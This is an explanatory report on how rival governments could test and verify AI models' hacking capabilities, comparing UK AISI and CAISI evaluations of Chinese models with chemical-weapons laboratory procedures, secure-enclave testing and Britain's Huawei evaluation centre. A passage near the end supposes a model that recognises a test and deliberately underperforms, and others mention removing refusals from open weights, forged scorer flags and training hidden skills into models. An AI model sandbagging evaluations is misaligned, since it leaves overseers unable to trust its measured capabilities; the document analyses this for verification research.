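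The two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the top American models' average score as 76.2 percent, but notes that the models are unnamed.

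The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 percent if the attempts were independent. The network had no defenders, so the result is a better guide to the risk for small, badly protected companies than for a bank.

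By December the Chinese models had improved considerably. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's newer model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest one. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack by the Chinese model cost about $42.

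| Chinese model | Tester and date of report | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Modest improvement on V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability like that of a model four months older |
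| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, December 2026 | Matched an American model from June on three simulated networks |

### The developers' own accounts

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI got much lower results, mainly because it used different benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any scores, which guards against picking the tests that Chinese models fail. Some of the benchmarks are secret so that no developer can train a model on the answers. This makes the scores more reliable, but DeepSeek cannot check them.

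Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, one of the secret benchmarks. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures on those subjects could not be compared with the developer's.

China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot, besides publishing scores, had deliberately limited the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. A state might make the same kind of promise in an arms control agreement. Within six weeks, a foreign government's laboratory, UK AISI, had tested the model. It was far better at hacking than Kimi K3 and refused none of the hacking tasks. This doesn't prove that Moonshot broke its word, because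 the model might have been even better without the limits, and a test of the finished model can't show how strong an unrestricted version would have been. A promise to keep the model below a stated score would be much easier to check.

### Testing without consent

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not refuse access, watch the tests or give CAISI a weaker version than other users got. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

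Such tests are also cheap to run. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run on The Last Ones at roughly $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against $85 for Opus 4.6. Building a realistic network to attack costs far more, but a middle-sized country could afford both the network and the tests.

Although the laboratories had the weights, they did not measure everything an attacker could do. Someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and CAISI didn't test any model altered in this way. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the best performance and says its results are probably slight underestimates. A government that suspected a hidden ability would have to retrain the model to look for it.

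The method depends on the developer's choice to publish the model's weights. When UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 on 23 July, Moonshot had released the model but not yet its weights, which were due by 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which hacking tests the agencies could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published the weights afterwards. If it had not, outsiders could have run only the limited tests.

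A foreign laboratory can test a fully closed model by signing up as a customer, but the safeguards stay on and the developer can see every request. The developer's government can also block this access. According to the Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export control rules in 2026 to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5. Foreign laboratories cannot test models that a company keeps for internal use, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

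Another drawback of open weights for arms control is that the test comes too late. UK AISI points out that once people have copied the weights, a developer can't recall them and can no longer monitor or ban users. When the British results appeared, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public since November. That is too late by Paul Nitze's standard for detecting violations, since the other side can only prepare its defences. UK AISI estimated in July that hacking abilities reach open models four to seven months after they appear in closed ones, which gives defenders that long to prepare.

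### Testing among partners

Friendly governments test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not among the ten founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

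In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, the model's tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method changed the results. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for AI measurement, according to NIST.

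CAISI's own reports show how such differences arise. On a popular software engineering benchmark, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers, probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text the model may process. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out an answer format that Z.ai recommends.

The result also depends on the test. When UK AISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro short hacking tasks, it performed like a model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI regards its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and notes that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

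GLM-5.2 has two different scores on the same benchmark. CAISI gave it 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, but its joint report with the British two weeks later gave 24 percent. The agencies don't explain the difference, which could plausibly come from a change in the set-up. Between allies, engineers can sort this out. But if a treaty banned the release of any model that scored above 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would comply according to the first report but not the second. The parties would have to agree on the software, the instructions, the budget for each attempt and a margin of error before they argued about any particular model.

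### The classified tests in the United States

The June 2026 executive order added a second kind of government testing, the secret testing of American models. National security agencies lead it, in coordination with CAISI. According to the Asia Society, they use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The benchmark is classified because a published threshold could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence.

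Developers may decline to hand over a covered model in the 30 days before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI already let CAISI evaluate their models, also under voluntary agreements. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. In an older precedent for secret tests, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have examined Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

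Outsiders know little about how the new process works. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign government has little reason to be reassured that a model has passed when even Americans can't read the framework.

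Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would have an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board that includes outside experts design the tests that determine which abilities pose a serious risk. Five agencies or departments would choose some of the members, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint others from outside government, including experts who work for AI developers and experts with no ties to them. Members would need Top Secret clearance and would have to publicly disclose their financial interests. Independent researchers could also try out models before release on a secure system run by the National Security Agency (NSA), with limits on what they may publish.

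Unlike the executive order, the bill would make early access compulsory, so developers could not decline to take part. They would have to give the NSA their model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Those that didn't would get a week's warning and then face fines of at least $100,000 a day. This would not reassure a rival state, because the NSA is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

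CAISI's public role has shrunk. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). It still issued two reports in July, both about Chinese models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office,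 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Who evaluates models in China

China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Developers need the Cyberspace Administration's approval before they open a chatbot to the public, but the agency mostly checks for political and other forbidden content. The army and the ministries responsible for industry, science, foreign affairs, policing and state security also have a stake in AI.

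Much of the technical skill is in universities and research institutes. Several of them, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It dates from early 2025 and represents China in talks with other countries' AI institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, not a government laboratory with its own testing programme, and it cannot order a company to submit a model.

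The Asia Society argues that Beijing's lack of an evaluator with clear authority over the risks of frontier models is a serious obstacle to any agreement. American testers would have no counterpart with whom to define a dangerous level of hacking ability or repeat a disputed test. The United States has a milder version of the same problem, because CAISI has the expertise but other agencies have the power. The first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, involved mostly diplomats and security officials. The channel did not outlast the change of American president, which the Asia Society blames on the lack of technical staff with authority.

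A laboratory needs time to build tests and to learn how they go wrong, as the two scores for GLM-5.2 illustrate. A government that waits for a treaty before hiring testers will depend on the other side's test results in the meantime. Starting early may still make only a limited difference, because the Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and Beijing could create a laboratory fairly quickly if it wanted an agreement.

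### Would a rival believe the results?

CAISI is independent of the Chinese companies it tests, but not of the US government, which competes with China's. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess "adversary" AI systems, including for malign foreign influence. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek results, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese official could reasonably read the report as an advertisement for American AI. The Asia Society wants CAISI's experts involved in talks with Beijing but considers the centre an awkward diplomatic counterpart, because its work ties it to sometimes politicised judgments of Chinese models.

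The results look fairer than the announcements. In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but seven months later it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijackers. Britain's own tests also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, though Britain is a close ally of the United States. It isn't clear which way an American bias would push the scores, because a low score for a Chinese model helps to sell American ones and a high score helps to justify restrictions on China.

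A laboratory does not always have to be neutral. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each counted the other's missile silos with its own satellites and trusted its own photographs. Similarly, a government that tests a rival's open-weight model can rely on its own results. It needs a neutral laboratory only when it wants to convince someone else, such as an ally or the country it accuses of cheating.

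Open weights help with that as well, because the accused can repeat the test. Both sides could compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, then run the same public benchmark with the same settings, many of which CAISI publishes. A Chinese laboratory could check GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench this way, but not its score on PortBench, which is secret. It also could not check the American models' scores in the comparison, because CAISI used closed models with some safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions.

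This imbalance would be a problem for any limit that applied to both countries, because the United States could test China's best open models at will, while China would have to rely on what the US government said about the strongest American ones. The Chinese government could end the imbalance at any time by telling its companies to stop publishing their models' weights.

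## How chemical-weapons laboratories test samples, and what an AI model would need

A country that can't test its rival's closed models has to rely on what the rival says about them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, faces a similar lack of trust. Neither Russia nor the United States would accept a finding by the other's laboratory that a soil sample contained nerve agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, therefore sends samples to at least two laboratories from a pool that includes Russian and American ones.

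As of March, the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed 29 laboratories in 24 countries for testing environmental samples, such as soil and water. The United States, Russia and China have two each and Iran has one. Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries, including Britain's at Porton Down. The OPCW requires laboratories to prove repeatedly that they get the right answer, and it arranges the work so that cheating is difficult, but it does not require them to be independent of their governments.

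### How a laboratory qualifies

A laboratory first needs accreditation to ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and then has to pass the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, another laboratory adds small amounts of relevant chemicals to samples and the participants try to identify them. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test with six samples and a 15-day limit. The chemicals are present at 1 to 50 parts per million, and the organisers often add a substance such as diesel fuel to obscure them. Participants must confirm each chemical by at least two techniques.

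To qualify, a laboratory must have taken part in three of the last five tests, and its last three grades must be all As or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every year to stay in the pool.

The marking is much harsher on false alarms than on omissions. In a 2024 test, laboratories in Algeria and Belgium each missed one chemical and got a B, but a laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F (OPCW, 2025). Three of the 21 regular participants in an earlier test failed this way (OPCW, 2022). An OPCW introduction to sampling lists false positives among the biggest challenges in the work, since a wrong result could lead to a false accusation against a government.

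If a laboratory does badly, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and either suspends it or removes it from the pool. Four of the 29 were suspended in March 2026. The four with a C or worse among their recent grades were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories had straight As. A marking system that favoured the West would probably not have produced those grades.

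### From the sample to the result

Inspectors normally split a sample into eight portions. They test two on site, keep five for outside laboratories and give one to the inspected country so that it can check the result.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) follows one sample through the remaining steps. A team leader collected a liquid from a laboratory in Singapore, split it, sealed the vials and packed them in a transport container. Fibre-optic seals on such containers show whether anyone has opened them in transit. The container flew to Luxembourg on a cargo plane and continued by road, with an OPCW escort, to the organisation's laboratory at Rijswijk, near The Hague. Staff there checked the seals and weights and stored the vials in an archive that nobody could enter alone.

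While the container was travelling, the staff prepared two liquids that looked exactly like the real sample. One, the matrix blank, was a similar liquid with no relevant chemicals. The other, the control sample, was the same liquid as the blank but with a known chemical at a known concentration. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one vial of the real sample, one blank and one control, and had 14 days to report.

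All three laboratories found the right chemical in the control and nothing in the blank, and they all found the same banned or restricted chemical in the real sample. The blank would have revealed contaminated equipment, and the control would have revealed a failure to detect a chemical that was present. Together they also make it harder to lie. If a government ordered its laboratory to report nothing, the laboratory would have to work out which vial held the real sample, because it would fail the control if it reported nothing for all three.

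The OPCW concluded that its proficiency tests should include unmarked blanks and controls as well. Slides published by AFAD, Turkey's disaster management agency, show that participants now receive two sets, each containing a sample, a blank and a control.

Transporting the samples proved difficult. Any airline or pilot may refuse to carry them, and the flight to Los Angeles left three days late because a clearance had not arrived. Some countries also object to letting samples leave. When the US Senate approved the convention, it barred samples collected on American soil from going abroad for analysis.

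### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, was also exposed. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists had developed, and blamed Russia. It then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

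The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how its experts checked the three victims' identities against photo ID, took their blood, and collected samples from places where poison might remain. They also asked for portions of the samples British officials had collected earlier, to check Britain's analysis.

The team brought the sealed samples to Rijswijk on 23 March. Staff split them in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Two laboratories tested the environmental samples and another two tested the samples from the victims. The OPCW told no member state which laboratories it had chosen.

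On 12 April the OPCW announced that the laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and found almost no impurities in it. The public summary did not name the chemical, but member states could read the name in a classified report. The tests did not show who had used it.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named the Swiss laboratory at Spiez as one of the four. He said it had found a Novichok agent and BZ, an incapacitating drug that had been in American and British arsenals but, he said, never in Russian ones. In TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he asks why the OPCW left out the BZ finding and suggests that BZ fitted the victims' symptoms better. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary published on a chemical-weapons blog, points out that Lavrov wrongly called BZ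 a nerve agent and that Russia had its own variant of the drug.

In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü explained that OPCW staff had put an ingredient of BZ in the control sample, and that both laboratories had found and reported it. The ingredient had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW called Lavrov's comments a breach of the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Russia's foreign ministry replied that the explanation did not fit its own data, The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

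The dispute did little to discredit the chemical findings, since even by Lavrov's account the Swiss laboratory found a Novichok agent. The secrecy caused more trouble. The OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities, so other governments could not compare Lavrov's claim with what the laboratory had written, and Spiez could neither confirm nor deny that it had taken part. Publishing the reports would have made his claim easier to refute, but it would also have shown every government which laboratories to pressure. Russia also had no portion of the samples to test, because the reference portion goes to the country where the inspectors work, which was not the country accused. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2018), Russia complained about British secrecy and that the public summary was only a page and a half long.

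A similar argument is going on over Ukraine. The OPCW (2025) reported that designated laboratories, working separately, found the riot-control gas CS in grenades and soil from the front line. Using CS in war violates the convention. For nine of the samples, the record of who had held them began with Ukraine's own account, which the OPCW's experts corroborated. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the OPCW did not say in its report who had used the gas. In July 2025 Russia's mission in The Hague told TASS that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis.

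### When two laboratories make the same mistake

Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a banned chemical in 2 percent of clean samples. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same sample is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent

That is one clean sample in 2,500. Now suppose that a share *s* of each laboratory's errors comes from a flaw they have in common. The chance that both are wrong becomes roughly

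0.02*s* + (0.02(1 − *s*))²

If a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the two laboratories wrongly agree about 0.23 percent of the time, six times as often as if their errors were independent. If half do, the figure is about 1 percent. If all of them do, it is 2 percent, and the second laboratory adds nothing. Adding more laboratories doesn't help much when many errors have a common cause. A third laboratory would cut the risk to 0.0008 percent if all errors were independent, but the risk stays at about 1 percent if half of them have a common cause.

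In *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (2026), Koester, Alfaro and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California describe how one such flaw nearly misled them during a proficiency test. Laboratories usually identify a chemical by breaking it into fragments, measuring the fragments' masses and looking up the resulting pattern, or spectrum, in a library. A widely used library named the chemical in one sample as 2-hydroxyethyl vinyl sulfone, with an 85 percent probability. The Livermore team then made some of that substance and found that its spectrum was different, which meant the library's entry was wrong. The sample actually contained 1,4-oxathiane 4,4-dioxide, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement and forms when mustard gas breaks down.

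Two laboratories that relied on the library would have agreed on the same wrong name, though unrelated mistakes would probably have led them to different ones. Blanks and controls would not have caught the error, because neither contains the misfiled substance, but testing the sample by different methods can catch such errors. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes how a Dutch and a German laboratory examined tissue from one victim by several methods and got matching results, which is much better evidence than two runs of one procedure.

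AI laboratories would have the same problem if they shared software. The scorer that OpenAI used for ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the attack on Hugging Face, would have accepted forged flags. If laboratories in two countries had run the test with that scorer, both could have reported a skill that the model didn't have.

### The same procedure for an AI model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how one country could test another's closed model without the developer revealing the model's weights or the tester revealing its questions.

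The developer first computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the model's weights and the code that runs it, and gives the hash to the tester. The hash serves the same purpose as the seal on a vial. Both sides then read and approve the code for the test.

The test runs in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the approved code and releases only the results that both parties agreed to share. Anyone who needs to check that the model in use is the one that passed can then compare the two models' fingerprints.

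Both sides have to be sure that the enclave is real and is running the code they approved. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software and signs the list of hashes. Each side compares the list with the software it has approved and sends its data only if everything matches. Each side also includes a fresh random number in its request, so that the operator can't answer with an old list.

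A developer may not want to show a foreign government the code that runs its model. It can black out parts of the code, and the enclave checks that these parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. The tester then knows, without reading the hidden code, that this code can't send the questions anywhere.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a signed certificate that links the fingerprint of the model, the test and the score. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, each answer can come with proof that it came from the model with that score. However, this design can test only smaller models, so a developer may have to test a compressed version and argue that the score also holds for the full model. The two versions have different fingerprints, which would be a serious problem for a treaty that depended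 on matching fingerprints.

### A trial with a Google model

Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, also report the first trial in which an enclave kept one organisation's model and another's questions secret at the same time. The model, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had not been shown to any model before. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

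In an earlier trial in 2024, the British institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but it did not protect anything valuable.

The new trial protected valuable secrets but left out some safeguards that the method calls for. Google would have had to rewrite much of the model's code to use only functions that an outsider could check. The team judged this too much work, and AVERI agreed to go ahead with code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running.

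AVERI could reasonably accept this, since it had little reason to think that Google would put much effort into stealing a set of questions. A Chinese laboratory would see it differently, because an enclave's security depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this trial, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, and the protected chips came from Nvidia and Intel. All three are American companies, and the US government could put pressure on them.

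The encryption slows the computer by less than 5 percent. According to the paper, most of the remaining delay came from legal agreements and code review. These would presumably take much longer between rival governments than they did between Google and its partners.

### What a hostile state could break

Scher and Thiergart consider the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state. Nvidia did not design its protected mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and the chips have not been tested enough in the real world. At the time of their report, the mode worked on only one chip at a time, while the largest models need many. The researchers who ran the 2026 trial also used one chip, and they name large clusters as the next step.

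The risks depend on which country the computer is in. In the tester's country, the tester's engineers can try to open the chip and steal the weights. In the developer's country, the developer's engineers can try to read the questions, or extract the chip's private key and sign a false result. A stolen key is especially dangerous because the forged report would look exactly like a genuine one. Developers would probably insist on keeping the computer in their own country, since a tester can write new questions but nobody can take back stolen weights. The tester would then have to worry about forgery.

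| Step | For a chemical sample | For an AI model | Does it exist? | What a hostile state could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix what the laboratory tests | Seal and weigh the vials | Record the fingerprint of the weights and code | Yes | Submit a weaker model |
| Agree on the method | Common instructions and marking rules | Both sides approve the code | Yes, but Google's trial left some code unchecked | Hide a flaw in code the tester can't read |
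| Keep secrets | Secrecy agreements; hide the laboratories' names | Run the test in an enclave | Yes, on one chip with a light model | Extract the chip's key, or lean on its manufacturer |
| Repeat the test | Send portions to two laboratories | Two countries' laboratories each send their own questions | The same tools would allow it | Exploit a flaw in software they share |
| Tie the result to the real thing | Record everyone who handled the sample | Match the fingerprint of the model in use | Not ready for states | Run a different model on hidden computers |

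Scher and Thiergart rate the last step as moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to four years. If current chips have flaws that nobody can repair, countries would have to wait for new chips. Finding hidden computers is a separate problem that falls under monitoring AI chips.

In the meantime, they suggest cruder methods. Inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, although the developer would worry about what they saw. The two countries could build a data centre that both trusted, but the tester would still need proof that the developer had brought the right model. After release, the tester could repeat some of the tests as an ordinary customer and see whether the scores were similar. They also list stealing the rival's model and testing it at home, which needs no cooperation but would discourage the rival from signing an agreement.

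### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a soil sample, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform below its ability. Its failures would then prove little, as with any negative result. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. But the model must read the questions to answer them, so the enclave can't stop it from recognising the test.

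The hazard is also much easier to define in chemistry. The convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in schedules. Sarin, for example, belongs to a scheduled class of hundreds of compounds, and a chemist can tell whether a substance belongs to that class. The lists have gaps, and after the Salisbury attack the OPCW had to propose adding the poison used there to its reference database. AI has no such list, so a treaty would have to rely on test scores, which depend on how the tests are set up.

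Chemists have a small version of this difficulty, because a laboratory that looks harder finds more. In the 2003 exercise, one laboratory reported an extra chemical in the real sample because it had concentrated the sample heavily before testing. The OPCW sets a minimum concentration for its tests so that everyone knows which traces count. An agreed budget for each AI test would serve the same purpose. But a trace below the OPCW's limit is usually too small to hurt anyone, while an attacker who spends more than the agreed budget on a model may get a dangerous result.

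The developer can also retrain a model after the test, and a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change mattered. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof records of every change, which could show that the new model differs only slightly from the old one. Such records would catch a wholesale replacement but would be less useful against a developer that made a small change to remove the model's refusals.

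If someone disputes a chemical result, another laboratory can test the portion of the sample that stays in the archive. A model's fingerprint can't replace that portion, because a tester needs the weights to repeat the test, and the developer may have deleted them or may refuse to produce them. An agreement would therefore have to require developers to keep an encrypted copy of every model that they submit.

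The proficiency tests would be easier to copy than the rest of the system. An organiser could take several open-weight models, train a hidden hacking skill into some of them and leave the others unchanged as blanks. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, China and elsewhere would then have two weeks to say which models had the skill. Because the models are open-weight, no developer would have to reveal a secret model and no one would need an enclave. The grades would show which laboratories could find a hidden skill and which reported skills that weren't there. Three As would make it harder for Washington and Beijing to dismiss each other's laboratories.

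## Britain's Huawei laboratory and the Common Criteria

Britain did not fully trust China, so it had the Chinese company Huawei pay for a laboratory where British staff with high security clearance looked for flaws in the equipment Huawei sold to British telephone and internet operators. The laboratory, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

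Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. By 2015 it also supplied Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. An accidental or planted flaw in its equipment could let an attacker read people's traffic or shut down part of the network. The government and Huawei therefore agreed on a set of safeguards in 2010, and the laboratory was one of the most important.

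### Who controlled the laboratory

Huawei owned the laboratory and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). The staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. Andy Hopkins, who ran the laboratory until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A GCHQ official chaired the panel that chose his successor, and Huawei ratified the choice.

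Parliament's intelligence committee asked for a review of these arrangements in 2013, and the oversight board followed early in 2014. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ, who later also headed the agency's public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired the board. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei and the operators. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed, but the board agreed its annual reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them.

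Each year, the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the laboratory's budget, hiring or reports. They never found a major problem, but they did find that Huawei had been setting staff bonuses without first showing them to the laboratory's managers, and that in 2019 it had received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators did.

Huawei paid its assessor, as AI developers may under California's SB 813. But Huawei could not choose a more lenient assessor, and the NCSC approved the list of products to examine.

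### What the staff examined

The laboratory did two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, staff tested one piece of equipment by itself, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they copied part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. In 2014 the laboratory had 25 staff and completed five product evaluations and four solution evaluations. In 2019 it had 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations and four solution evaluations.

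The laboratory set priorities by considering how widely operators used a type of equipment, how sensitive its data were and how easily an attacker could reach it. According to the board's *Annual Report 2016*, the method did not consider who made the equipment. The laboratory identified mobile phone masts and the systems that control them as a significant risk.

From 2012, staff who found a flaw told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the full details until Britain had protected itself, as happened in 2019. Such a delay reverses the usual order of coordinated disclosure, in which the maker is told first. It also meant Huawei was paying for research that Britain could temporarily withhold from it.

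### Rebuilding the software

Huawei let the laboratory read its source code, the text that programmers write. Before telephone equipment can run this code, a program called a compiler has to translate it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that the machine executes. An inspector who has read only the source code has to make sure that the binary in the network came from that version of the code.

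Checking this means compiling the source code again and comparing the result with the binary that the company shipped. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same binary. The board used a slightly looser test, which it called "binary equivalence", that allowed easily explained differences between the two binaries.

The laboratory first tried this in 2011 and failed, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei redelivered the code in full by the end of 2017, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018*, and the new packages were all larger. By then it was clear that Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products either.

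The board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines that still contained files from earlier builds. Some of its compilers were years out of date, and some could turn the same source code into different binaries. Copies of a component with the same version number could differ significantly. After much work, the laboratory and Huawei made one broadband product reproducible. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

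By the end of 2019 the laboratory had verified eight builds, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised to make such verification possible for all its British network products from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process.

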